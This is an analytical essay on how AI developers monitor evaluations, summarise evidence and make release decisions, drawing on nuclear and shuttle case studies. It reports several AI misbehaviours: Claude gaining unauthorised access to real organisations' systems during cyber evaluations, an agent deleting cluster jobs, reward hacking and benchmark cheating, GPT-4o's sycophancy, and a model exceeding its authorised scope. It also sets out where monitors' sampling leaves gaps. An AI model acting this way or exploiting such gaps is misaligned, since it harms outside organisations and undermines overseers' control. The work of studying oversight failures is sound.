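OpenAI's disclosure of the breach on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July, staff had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, and the earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the incidents.

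Overload is a poor explanation for the three-month delay, because the search took about a day. At the monitor's error rates in the million-run example, these 141,006 runs would have produced about 146 alerts, five of them real. One person could have read them all in 24 hours of work, which would have been spread over several months.

A lack of monitoring is a much better explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, especially those involving outside companies. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally used automated tools to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

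Shared responsibility was also a problem. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, left the test environment with internet access when Anthropic believed it had none. Anthropic says both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. When two companies can make the same check, each may assume the other has done it.

In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar argues that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair for the systems Anthropic had in the spring. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi also doubts Anthropic's claim that monitoring would reveal badly misbehaving models. He says all 141,006 runs had open internet access, but Anthropic said only that Claude could have obtained it. His doubt is still reasonable, because the company found the incidents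 only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look.

The July review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic later explained that the AI agents it used to search for the relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of runs with internet access, which contained the incident. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, so the oldest of the four incidents had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

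Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At ten minutes per transcript, human review would have taken 1.5 million hours, or more than 700 years of full-time work for one person. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding them again is only mildly reassuring, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

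The July omission was a failure of coverage, which is easy to check. Staff can pick runs at random from a complete list and confirm that the search included them, without reading any transcripts. If a search had left out 5% of the runs, 60 random picks would have a 95% chance of including at least one omitted run.

### How many runs reach a person

Anthropic also monitors how its staff use its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), AI monitors read some of this internal traffic, a second stage removes false positives, and about 50 runs a week go to researchers for manual review.

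Reviewing fifty runs at ten minutes each would take about eight hours. Ten minutes may be too little, because Claude worked for 10 to 34 hours in each of the runs behind the four incidents. At an hour each, the weekly review would take 50 hours, which a small team could still manage.

A queue can be short because little is going wrong or because the monitors read little. The first two columns below give the sampling rates that ai.rud.is reports. The others are calculated on the assumption that the monitor recognises 90% of the suspicious actions it reads and that each action is selected independently.

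| Internal traffic | Share the monitor reads | Chance of flagging one suspicious action | Chance of flagging at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning by common types of agent | All | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 22.5% | Almost 100% |
| Other extended reasoning with tools | 5% | 4.5% | 99% |
| Other traffic with tools | 0.2% | 0.18% | 16% |
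| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.018% | 1.8% |

Sampling can work well for long runs if the monitor checks at least a few per cent of the traffic. At 0.2%, it would probably miss even a run with 100 suspicious actions. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its assessment of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at this rate. The last column is optimistic, because a monitor that misclassifies one action in a run may misclassify the rest for the same reason.

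Some AI activity is not monitored at all. ai.rud.is describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and that agent started others, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

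Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting disabled both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. About 50,000 contractors had access between May 2025 and April 2026. No flags reached reviewers, so they were not overloaded. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts it still had. Excluding deliberate safety testing, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

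When a monitor sends no alerts, it may be broken, or there may be nothing to flag. A developer can tell the difference by regularly sending a harmless test case that should trigger an alert. If it did this every day and investigated whenever no alert arrived, it could discover a fault like the contractor one within a day instead of 11 months. OpenAI is adding automated probes to its research systems for a similar purpose.

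Reviews of customers' accounts can involve far more human work. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and received 398,000 appeals. If a person spent ten minutes on each appeal, the work would occupy more than 60 full-time staff for those six months. The company overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is the true error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but some of them never do.

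### Overload in training

The clearest account of overload at Anthropic concerns model training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in environments that reward success. If a flaw in an environment lets the model collect the reward without doing the task, training can teach the model to cheat. Anthropic used automated tools to find such flaws, and people had to judge each environment the tools flagged.

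By spring 2026, Anthropic was building environments faster than it could check them, and problems were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them. In the overload inequality, *A* had exceeded *r* × *T*. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required staff to recertify every environment they fixed. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

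Stopping the supply of new work gave Anthropic's reviewers time to catch up, which hospitals cannot do because patients keep arriving. Reviewers still dismissed some correctly flagged environments as false positives, which left the flawed environments in training for longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Dismissing these flags can have serious consequences. Anthropic deliberately trained an experimental model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model attacked computer systems and interfered with its own rewards. The experiment concentrated flaws that would normally be a small part of training, so it does not show how much harm dismissing one flag would do.

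### AI systems as readers

People cannot read millions of transcripts, so AI systems have to read some of them. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, describes using a tool called Docent to analyse 2,184 of 25,000 agent runs. The analysis revealed behaviour that a test score can hide. One model found a benchmark's answers online, and another entered a fixed value after failing to open the file it needed. These examples show that the tool can find such behaviour, but they don't show how much it misses.

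Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had found in July. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A different monitor, which reads models' reasoning afterwards, caught two of the incidents. In the third, Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor missed the incident because it treated that conclusion as correct.

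Three incidents are too few to measure accuracy. Catching two is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%, and even catching all three is compatible with a rate as low as 29%. Developers need many more known cases, including some that the monitor's designers have never seen.

The missed incident is important because other AI readers might make the same mistake. If two readers each miss a share *m* of serious runs, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

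*m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*).

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of the transcripts they should flag. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if they always make the same errors. Two copies of one model reading the same transcript will probably be closer to 10% than to 1%.

People can have the same blind spot. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After further analysis, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had said.

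Anthropic's later experiments suggest a way to make the readers more independent. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions from the incident, without the earlier context, and the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. A developer could therefore have one AI reader judge individual results without the earlier context and another judge the whole transcript, and send disagreements to a person. This would probably increase false positives, because a realistic simulation can look real out of context.

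Some developers also use models to review the assessments themselves. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August Risk Report includes Claude's own review of the report. Among other concerns, Claude wrote that a company that knows what it will measure may end up managing the measurement. thezvi had independently raised the same objection, so the review contained some substantive criticism. However, Claude may share the blind spots of the models it is assessing, and one good objection is little evidence of how many problems it missed.

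A developer could measure this by planting 20 errors, such as a wrong number or an unsupported conclusion, in a draft assessment and comparing how many Claude, another company's model and an outside expert each find. If Claude found 16, its true detection rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 56% and 94%.

### What random samples can find

People should also read some randomly chosen transcripts without first seeing the AI's verdict, because it might influence their own. But these samples are almost useless for finding the rarest events. In the million-run example, the monitor misses one serious run a week. Someone who read 100 unflagged runs every week would find such a run about once every 190 years.

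The alerts that the second filter discarded are a much better place to look, because about one in 530 is serious. Reading 100 of them a week would turn up a serious run roughly every five weeks. This would take 17 hours a week, nearly twice as long as reading the 57 alerts the filter kept, so a small team might have to read fewer and wait longer to find a serious run.

Random samples of all runs are better for discovering common problems that nobody told the monitor to look for. If 3% of runs contained such a problem, a sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including it. The reader would still have to recognise it as a problem, so at least some of the sample should go to people who did not design the monitor.

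## Designing dashboards and summaries

After staff have run the tests and sorted the alerts, someone has to turn the findings into a dashboard or summary that a chief executive or regulator can read before a meeting. A good one saves the reader hours without hiding the most important fact or leaving out what could be wrong with the conclusion.

### Building a summary in layers

The top layer gives the verdict and the main reason for it in two or three sentences. The middle layer shows the deciding measures, the few results that could overturn the verdict. The bottom layer is the full record of everything else, including transcripts, test settings and results that didn't affect the verdict.

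The writer can choose the deciding measures by checking how far each gate or guardrail result would have to move to change the verdict. The measures closest to their limits belong on the page, as does any strong evidence against the verdict, even if the reviewers decided that other evidence outweighed it.

For the novel-weapons decision on Claude Opus 5, the verdict would be that the model does not cross CB-2, because it did worse than Mythos 5 on a long biological design project. The deciding measures would show that the project had only three runs, that Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and that it worked without a scientist's help. The full record would contain the designs and the scores for every snapshot.

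Each claim in the verdict should link to the deciding measure behind it, and each measure to the exact result in the record. A benchmark's name is not precise enough for this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" through five levels: the family of related tests, the index that published the score, the particular test, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. The score comes from the advanced questions in a test called MATH-500. Someone who knew only the family name could easily compare it with a score on different questions.

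The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses a simpler method, numbering its claims and placing the evidence under each, so a reader who doubts a claim can find the evidence for it. The first claim, for example, is about what to expect before looking at any tests, and the sections under it cover experience with earlier models and the incentives in training.

Software can also copy verdicts and numbers directly from the record into the summary. This would have prevented the mismatch in the Fable 5 card, where the summary and the detailed assessment gave different risk levels.

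### The displays required after Three Mile Island

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required reactors to have a safety parameter display, a screen that lets operators check the state of the whole plant quickly. In instructions it issued in 1982, the NRC asked for enough information to judge five things:

- whether the nuclear reaction is under control
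- whether the core is being cooled
- whether the coolant system is intact
- whether radioactive material is escaping
- whether the containment building is in good condition

At Three Mile Island, a display organised by safety function rather than by equipment would have directed the operators away from the misleading valve light and towards the coolant's temperature and pressure, which together showed that the water was boiling.

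A related NRC regulation described something close to a layered summary. The display had to show operators a minimum set of measurements, provide the full range of measurements and their trends on demand, and warn when the plant approached a limit. At many plants, operators also use decision trees that assign each function a colour and indicate which emergency procedure to follow.

An AI developer could organise its dashboard the same way, around questions such as whether outsiders can get past the filters or whether staff would notice an agent breaking its access limits. If the dashboard only lists benchmark names, readers have to work out which question each benchmark relates to.

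In *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems* (1989), the NRC found that many nuclear plants' displays still did not meet its requirements. The NRC had also told plants to train operators to work without the displays, because the displays did not have to be as reliable as the main safety equipment. An AI developer's leaders likewise need to know how to reach the underlying evidence when they have reason to doubt the dashboard.

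### The Reactor Oversight Process

Since 2000, the NRC has summarized how safely each plant operates through its Reactor Oversight Process, which combines 17 performance indicators with inspection results. The indicators cover seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones: events that could start an accident, the systems that would limit one, the barriers that contain radiation, emergency preparedness, workers' radiation exposure, the public's radiation exposure, and security.

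Each indicator is green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern. One indicator counts unplanned scrams, or emergency shutdowns, per 7,000 hours of operation. It is green up to 3, white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25.

Inspectors' findings get the same colours. For many findings, the NRC estimates how much the problem increased the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and one of more than one in 10,000 is red. This common scale lets the NRC compare a faulty pump with a maintenance error.

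The Action Matrix then ties the colours to responses. The table simplifies its rules.

| Level | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is green | Routine inspections, and the plant corrects its own problems |
| 2 | One or two whites | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| 3 | One yellow, or three whites in the same broad area | A larger inspection, including whether the cause affects other systems |
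| 4 | One red, several yellows or repeated serious problems | A plant-wide inspection and possibly legal orders |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | The plant may not operate |

The NRC does not average the colours, so 16 green indicators cannot cancel out a red one. Plant managers also know in advance how the NRC will respond to each colour, and NRC staff need senior approval to depart from the matrix. The colours themselves are the least useful part of the system, so a developer that copies them for its executives also needs an agreed response to each one.

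AI developers can copy the NRC's matrix more easily than its thresholds. The NRC set some of those thresholds using detailed models of how equipment failures could lead to core damage. No comparable model connects a score on a biology test to the chance of an attack.

### When nearly every indicator is green

Critics have long pointed out that the indicators are almost always green. In *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office reported that fewer than 1% of indicator results since 2001 were not green. About 97% of the roughly 4,000 inspection findings were also green.

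This is partly because the NRC based the boundary between green and white on the industry's performance in the mid-1990s, and plants have since improved. The indicators are also insensitive. Suppose a plant runs for 8,000 hours a year and averages one unplanned scram every two years. Its scram indicator turns white only if it has at least four scrams in a year, which would happen by chance about once in 570 years. If its scram rate quadrupled, the indicator would still be green in 86% of years.

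An indicator can also measure the wrong thing. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining. The indicators had given no warning because the leak was below the limit for lost coolant.

A mostly green board is consistent with a working system, since most plants may be safe and inspectors look for problems that the indicators miss. Critics, however, take it as evidence that the indicators cannot detect decline, while the industry takes it as evidence of good performance that justifies fewer inspections. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise the process to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks, as part of a wider overhaul with final rules and guidance due within 18 months. If the NRC cuts inspections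 because the indicators are green, it will rely more on those indicators, which are its least sensitive evidence.

An AI developer can test whether its indicators will change colour by running them on a model with a known fault. If the indicator for filter bypasses stays green after someone secretly weakens the filters, its limit is too loose or it measures the wrong thing.

### The foam-strike slide

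On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers spent several days estimating the damage. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined one of the slides the engineers had used to present their analysis and included a critique of it by Edward Tufte, a specialist in the presentation of data. The slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager could take this to mean that the tiles were probably safe, but "conservatism" described the method for predicting damage, which had overestimated the damage in earlier tests.

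The most important fact was at the bottom of the slide, in small type. The foam that hit the wing had an estimated volume of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the 3-cubic-inch pieces used in the tests, so the tests provided little evidence of what it might have done. The slide also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a measured result to serious damage, without making clear which applied.

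A better title would have been "The tests cannot show whether foam this large damaged the wing". It is about as long as the original and puts the main weakness of the evidence where everyone would see it.

The slide was only part of the problem. NASA had come to accept foam strikes after earlier flights, and managers did not obtain the pictures of the wing that engineers wanted. The slide also concerned the tiles, while the fatal hole was in a panel on the wing's front edge. The Board found that a manager left out the engineers' uncertainties when condensing their presentation into a short spoken update for the team running the mission, so even an excellent slide would not have helped the people who heard only that update.

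Each time someone condenses a summary, they may drop a caveat. A simple protection is to include the main weakness of the evidence in the verdict itself, so that anyone who repeats the verdict also repeats the weakness. For example, a dashboard could say "Not CB-2, based on three runs", which is only four words longer than "Not CB-2".

### How AI developers summarise their evidence

Anthropic summarises the Opus 5 card in under three pages. The summary begins with verdicts on its catastrophic-risk thresholds and the resulting protections, so an executive can find both in the first paragraph.

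The summary leaves out the biological design project that the CB-2 verdict depended on, and that Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests. Someone who read only the summary would know the verdict but not what might overturn it. The only measured safety result in the summary is how often monitors caught the model trying to get around restrictions during internal use.

The September 2026 summary for Opus 5.5 is better on this point. Anthropic explains that the new model did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The summary does not name the weaknesses, so a biologist would still have to look them up. On AI research, Anthropic gives the limit as a sustained doubling of its pace of development because of AI, and says its internal measures do not show one. It leaves out the measured speed-up, so the reader cannot tell whether the company is at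 1.1 times its earlier pace or 1.9.

Anthropic adds that external testing produced consistent findings. One of the testers, METR (2026), tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, with ten business days of access through an ordinary API. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. METR stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. "Consistent" is a fair description, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that METR had confirmed the verdict.

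A launch announcement can also omit unfavourable results that appear in the system card. In the card's summary, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its tests of agents, which it ran without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have. A short safety paragraph near the top of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions the model's record scores on the behavioural audit and its better resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads). It also notes that the company's broader alignment testing still has limits, but it omits the low refusal rate. Most customers will read the announcement rather than the card, so the announcement should have included that result.

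Gemini 4 Argon has a short card and a very long report. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows a useful layer between them, an executive summary of about three pages. The section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a conclusion on page 31, after separate parts on outside testing and on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. If the card linked its biology verdict to page 31, a reader could check it in a few minutes.

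The report is harder to use for tracking change because Google switched its comparisons between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz complained about this and thought the clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Choosing which earlier model to compare against after seeing the results can create an appearance of progress. Suppose a new model is no better than either of two earlier ones, and chance alone decides how the three rank on each measure. The new model will beat any particular earlier one half the time, but it will beat at least one of them two-thirds of the time. On 12 measures, a developer would report an average of six improvements if it fixed the comparison in advance, and eight if it picked the more flattering comparison each time.

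Anthropic's summary of Opus 5 also switches between comparison models, citing Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 in different places. Some of this is reasonable, because the most capable earlier model is the best guide to new dangers, while customers mostly care about the model they are replacing. A developer could meet both needs by showing the same two comparisons for every measure.

### Formats proposed by outsiders

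The trading cards that Campsie and colleagues designed are the shortest of the outside formats. There are 28, one for each model, and visitors to the website can compare them side by side. This makes it easy to see when a developer has published much less than its rivals. For example, Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

A short card has little room for test conditions. Free Systems' card for GPT-6 Astra gives a headline score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models learn unfamiliar games, with only a few words about what the test measures. Campsie and colleagues themselves warn that developers may run the same benchmark with different tools or settings, so anyone comparing Astra with a rival would first have to find out how each developer ran the test.

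Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, focus on the context readers need to trust a result. They want evaluators to report who they are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. One especially useful item is what would make the result out of date, such as further training of the model.

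Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the evaluators' selection and pay. Thirteen had nothing on access, and 17 had nothing on selection or pay. The scores measure only how much the reports disclosed, so an excellent evaluation could score badly. METR's statement about its work on Opus 5.5 shows that an evaluator can cover access, payment and the developer's right to edit in a few sentences.

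*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format meant to be quick for developers to fill in and hard for users to miss. An EvalCard is a table of tests, metrics and scores, with and without extra prompting, to be posted on the page where people download or use the model. This is practical for a small developer with few staff. But in the sample card for OLMo 2, a small open model, the only safety evidence is a score of 80.6. According to a footnote, that score combines six sets of tests. The table has no column for uncertainty or for how high the score should be.

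The Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues come closest to a layered summary. They show every reader the same record in two modes. The default is a plain-language summary of what a test measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. A researcher can switch to a detailed mode that includes the settings. If the record lacks those settings, the summary includes a note that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

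The cards also show how limited the record is. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and grouped them by model, test and metric. At least one detail needed to repeat the test was missing in 96.5% of the groups. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the comparison ignores sampling error. Even so, a single reported score is clearly less certain than its decimal places suggest.

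The table compares Anthropic's summary with the three proposed formats.

| Question | Opus 5 summary | Audit Cards | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the verdict? | Given first | In an executive summary | None | None, by design |
| What must the developer do? | Names the protections | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Who ran the tests? | Names some outsiders | Identity, access and pay | Usually the developer | Developer or outsider |
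| What is wrong with the tests? | Not covered | Limitations and assumptions | Optional footnotes | Main caveat |
| How uncertain is the result? | Not covered | Under limitations | Not covered | Flags conflicting scores |

A release meeting needs the decision and the evidence together on one page. Anthropic's summary presents the decision best, while the outsiders' formats are better on the evidence. Nobody has yet shown that any of these formats improves decisions. The policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed liked the Evaluation Cards, and one thought they would save a great deal of time, but the cards have not yet been systematically tested with users.

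### A one-page summary for a fictional model

The example below is for Heron 3, an invented model, and all its numbers are invented too. The verdict comes first:

> Release Heron 3 to all customers as a chatbot. Do not release agents that work unattended, because attempts to get round access limits have more than doubled since Heron 2. Staff have not yet checked whether longer tasks explain the increase.

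The deciding measures follow. In the online version, each claim would link to the full results. The uncertainty column gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Claim | Result | Uncertainty | Threshold | Change since Heron 2 | Known weakness of the test | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filters stop novices getting help with known biological weapons | 1 of 200 expert attempts succeeded | 0.01% to 2.8% | At most 2 in 200 | Down from 2 | Each expert had only eight hours | Close the gap and retest |
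| The monitors notice when the model breaks its access limits | Caught 193 of 200 planted violations | 93% to 99% | At least 95% | Down from 196 | The monitors' designers wrote the violations | Have outsiders plant 400 more within a month |
| The model respects its access limits as well as Heron 2 did | 28 attempts to get round them in 2 million runs | 19 to 40 attempts | Not clearly above Heron 2 | Up from 12 in 2 million | Heron 3 does longer tasks | Withhold unattended agents |
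| The model cannot replace a leading weapons specialist | Finished 0 of 6 design projects | 0% to 46% | None finished | No change | The model worked without a scientist | Repeat with scientists before relaxing the filters |
| The model behaves the same when it knows it is being tested | Not tested | Unknown | Not set | Not tested for either model | No test exists | Design a test before releasing unattended agents |

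The page has no total or overall colour because either would let good rows hide bad ones. The untested claim has a row because readers rarely notice a missing test. If the table included only completed tests, it would look more reassuring because the developer had done less work.

Heron 3 passes in the two rows about filters and monitors, but the uncertainty extends past the threshold. These are still passes because the developer's rule was based on the count, but the leaders can see that they are not secure. To be 95% confident that experts succeed less than 1% of the time, the developer would need about 470 attempts with no more than the one success.

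The increase from 12 to 28 attempts is unlikely to be chance. If both models had the same rate, a split at least that uneven in this direction would occur less than 1% of the time. But the weakness column lists another possible explanation. If Heron 3's runs were twice as long, we would expect about 24 attempts at Heron 2's rate, so 28 would not be unusual. Staff should compare attempts per hour before anyone concludes that the model has become less obedient. Until then, the guardrail keeps the unattended agents from customers.

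The design projects need the most careful reading. None of the six succeeded, but with so few projects, the model's true success rate could still be almost half. A summary that gave only "0 of 6" would repeat the kind of mistake made on the foam-strike slide.

Before using a page like this, the developer should try it on several people who have not seen the full record. After five minutes, these readers should be able to say what the developer proposes to do, which result could reverse that decision and what nobody has tested. If most of them miss the increase in attempts to bypass access limits, the developer should redesign the page, even if everyone says it is clear.

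## Making and recording the deployment decision

Once leaders have a summary of the evidence, they have to decide whether to release the model. In most of the best-documented cases where decision-makers had an important warning, they noticed it and discussed it but gave it too little weight. If having too many measures damages such decisions, there should be cases in which they missed the warning among everything else.

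### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

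Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of skills and behaviour had generally shown good results. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares a new version given to some users with the old one, people seemed to like the update. The only bad sign came from experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model, some of whom said it "felt" slightly off.

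OpenAI says it had to choose between the testers' subjective doubts and the favourable results, and released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It now calls that the wrong decision. Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of the automated tests and the A/B test.

The people who made this decision knew about the testers' doubts, so overload explains little of it. A much more important cause was that none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

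The favourable results were also less independent than they seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and the A/B test counted the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to please users will get good ratings from them, so the test could not distinguish a more helpful model from a more flattering one.

A rough calculation shows how much weight the testers' unease deserved. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault that no test measures, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 17%. A good A/B result should not lower this estimate if flattery would also produce one. A 17% chance of a serious fault would justify spending a few days asking the testers for examples and writing a test based on them, though it might not justify cancelling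 the update.

OpenAI may have launched the update partly because it had become used to such releases. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it expected this one to be fairly subtle. The role of commercial pressure is harder to assess because OpenAI does not mention a deadline, and a company has little reason to disclose one. But OpenAI accepted "users like it" as the reason to launch, and that is a commercial argument as well as a measurement.

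OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B test results look good.

### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model meets if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. Anthropic had designed automated tests to rule this out, but the model did too well on most of them for them to do so. With experimental tools, it made one program run 427 times faster, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold improvement. On a set of research tasks, the model scored 0.612, just above the 0.6 at which Anthropic had said it would need to look more closely.

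For its closer look, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether, with three months of better tools, the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher in their field. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as a very low estimate of how much the model helped them, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace a researcher.

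Querying answers that contradicted each other was sensible, but Anthropic does not describe a similar check of the other 11 respondents. Following up only with people who said yes can only reduce the number of yeses. If two of the 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, the correct total would have been two, and nobody would have noticed. The follow-up also asked employees to defend an answer that was inconvenient for their employer.

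The change from five yeses to zero makes a large difference. If the 16 were a random sample of technical staff, five yeses would be compatible with a true share of 11% to 59%, while zero would be compatible with a share of up to about 17%. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yeses would put the model over the threshold. It said only that it would expect many, from most or all parts of the company.

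Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that Anthropic had replaced its formal tests with general impressions. He thought the release was probably acceptable, but he no longer trusted the process to reveal evidence that would justify stopping a more dangerous model. He also quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous but warned of groupthink and social pressure among the employees surveyed.

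Anthropic had other evidence for its verdict. In everyday use, the model still failed many research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found easy. Staff reported that it struggled to revise its plans and overlooked the effects of changes that no test covered. A short automated test can miss such weaknesses, so Anthropic was right to consult people, even though the survey was a poor way to do it.

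Anthropic also limited the consequences of being wrong. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have needed a certain level of security, which it already had, and a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. It wrote a sabotage risk report to that standard anyway. However, it published the report on 10 February, after the model was on sale, so outsiders could not use it to challenge the release beforehand.

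The main problem was that the tests had stopped working, and reading the results more carefully would not have helped. A lack of time made this worse. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 itself to repair the testing software and analyse results "under time pressure", and the company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation. Mowshowitz noted that only about two months had passed since the previous Opus model. The short gap suggests commercial pressure on the schedule, but there is no direct evidence that this pressure determined the verdict.

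### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, then confirmed on 28 September that it would not. In Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

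The decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that running many tests does not by itself lead to poor decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the previous model in dozens of sections, on subjects from jailbreaks to mental health, and includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. OpenAI was therefore already measuring the two behaviours that later stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas nobody had a score for the behaviour that mattered in GPT-4o. Improvements elsewhere in GPT-6.1 Astra did not outweigh its problems with those two behaviours.

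OpenAI faced pressure both to release GPT-6.1 Astra and to hold it back. Its developer conference was about to begin, and Anthropic launched a rival model on the same day. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* also describes a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general wanted to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents later that week. After the Hugging Face breach, another incident would have been very damaging. Under less scrutiny, OpenAI might have released the model despite the same test results.

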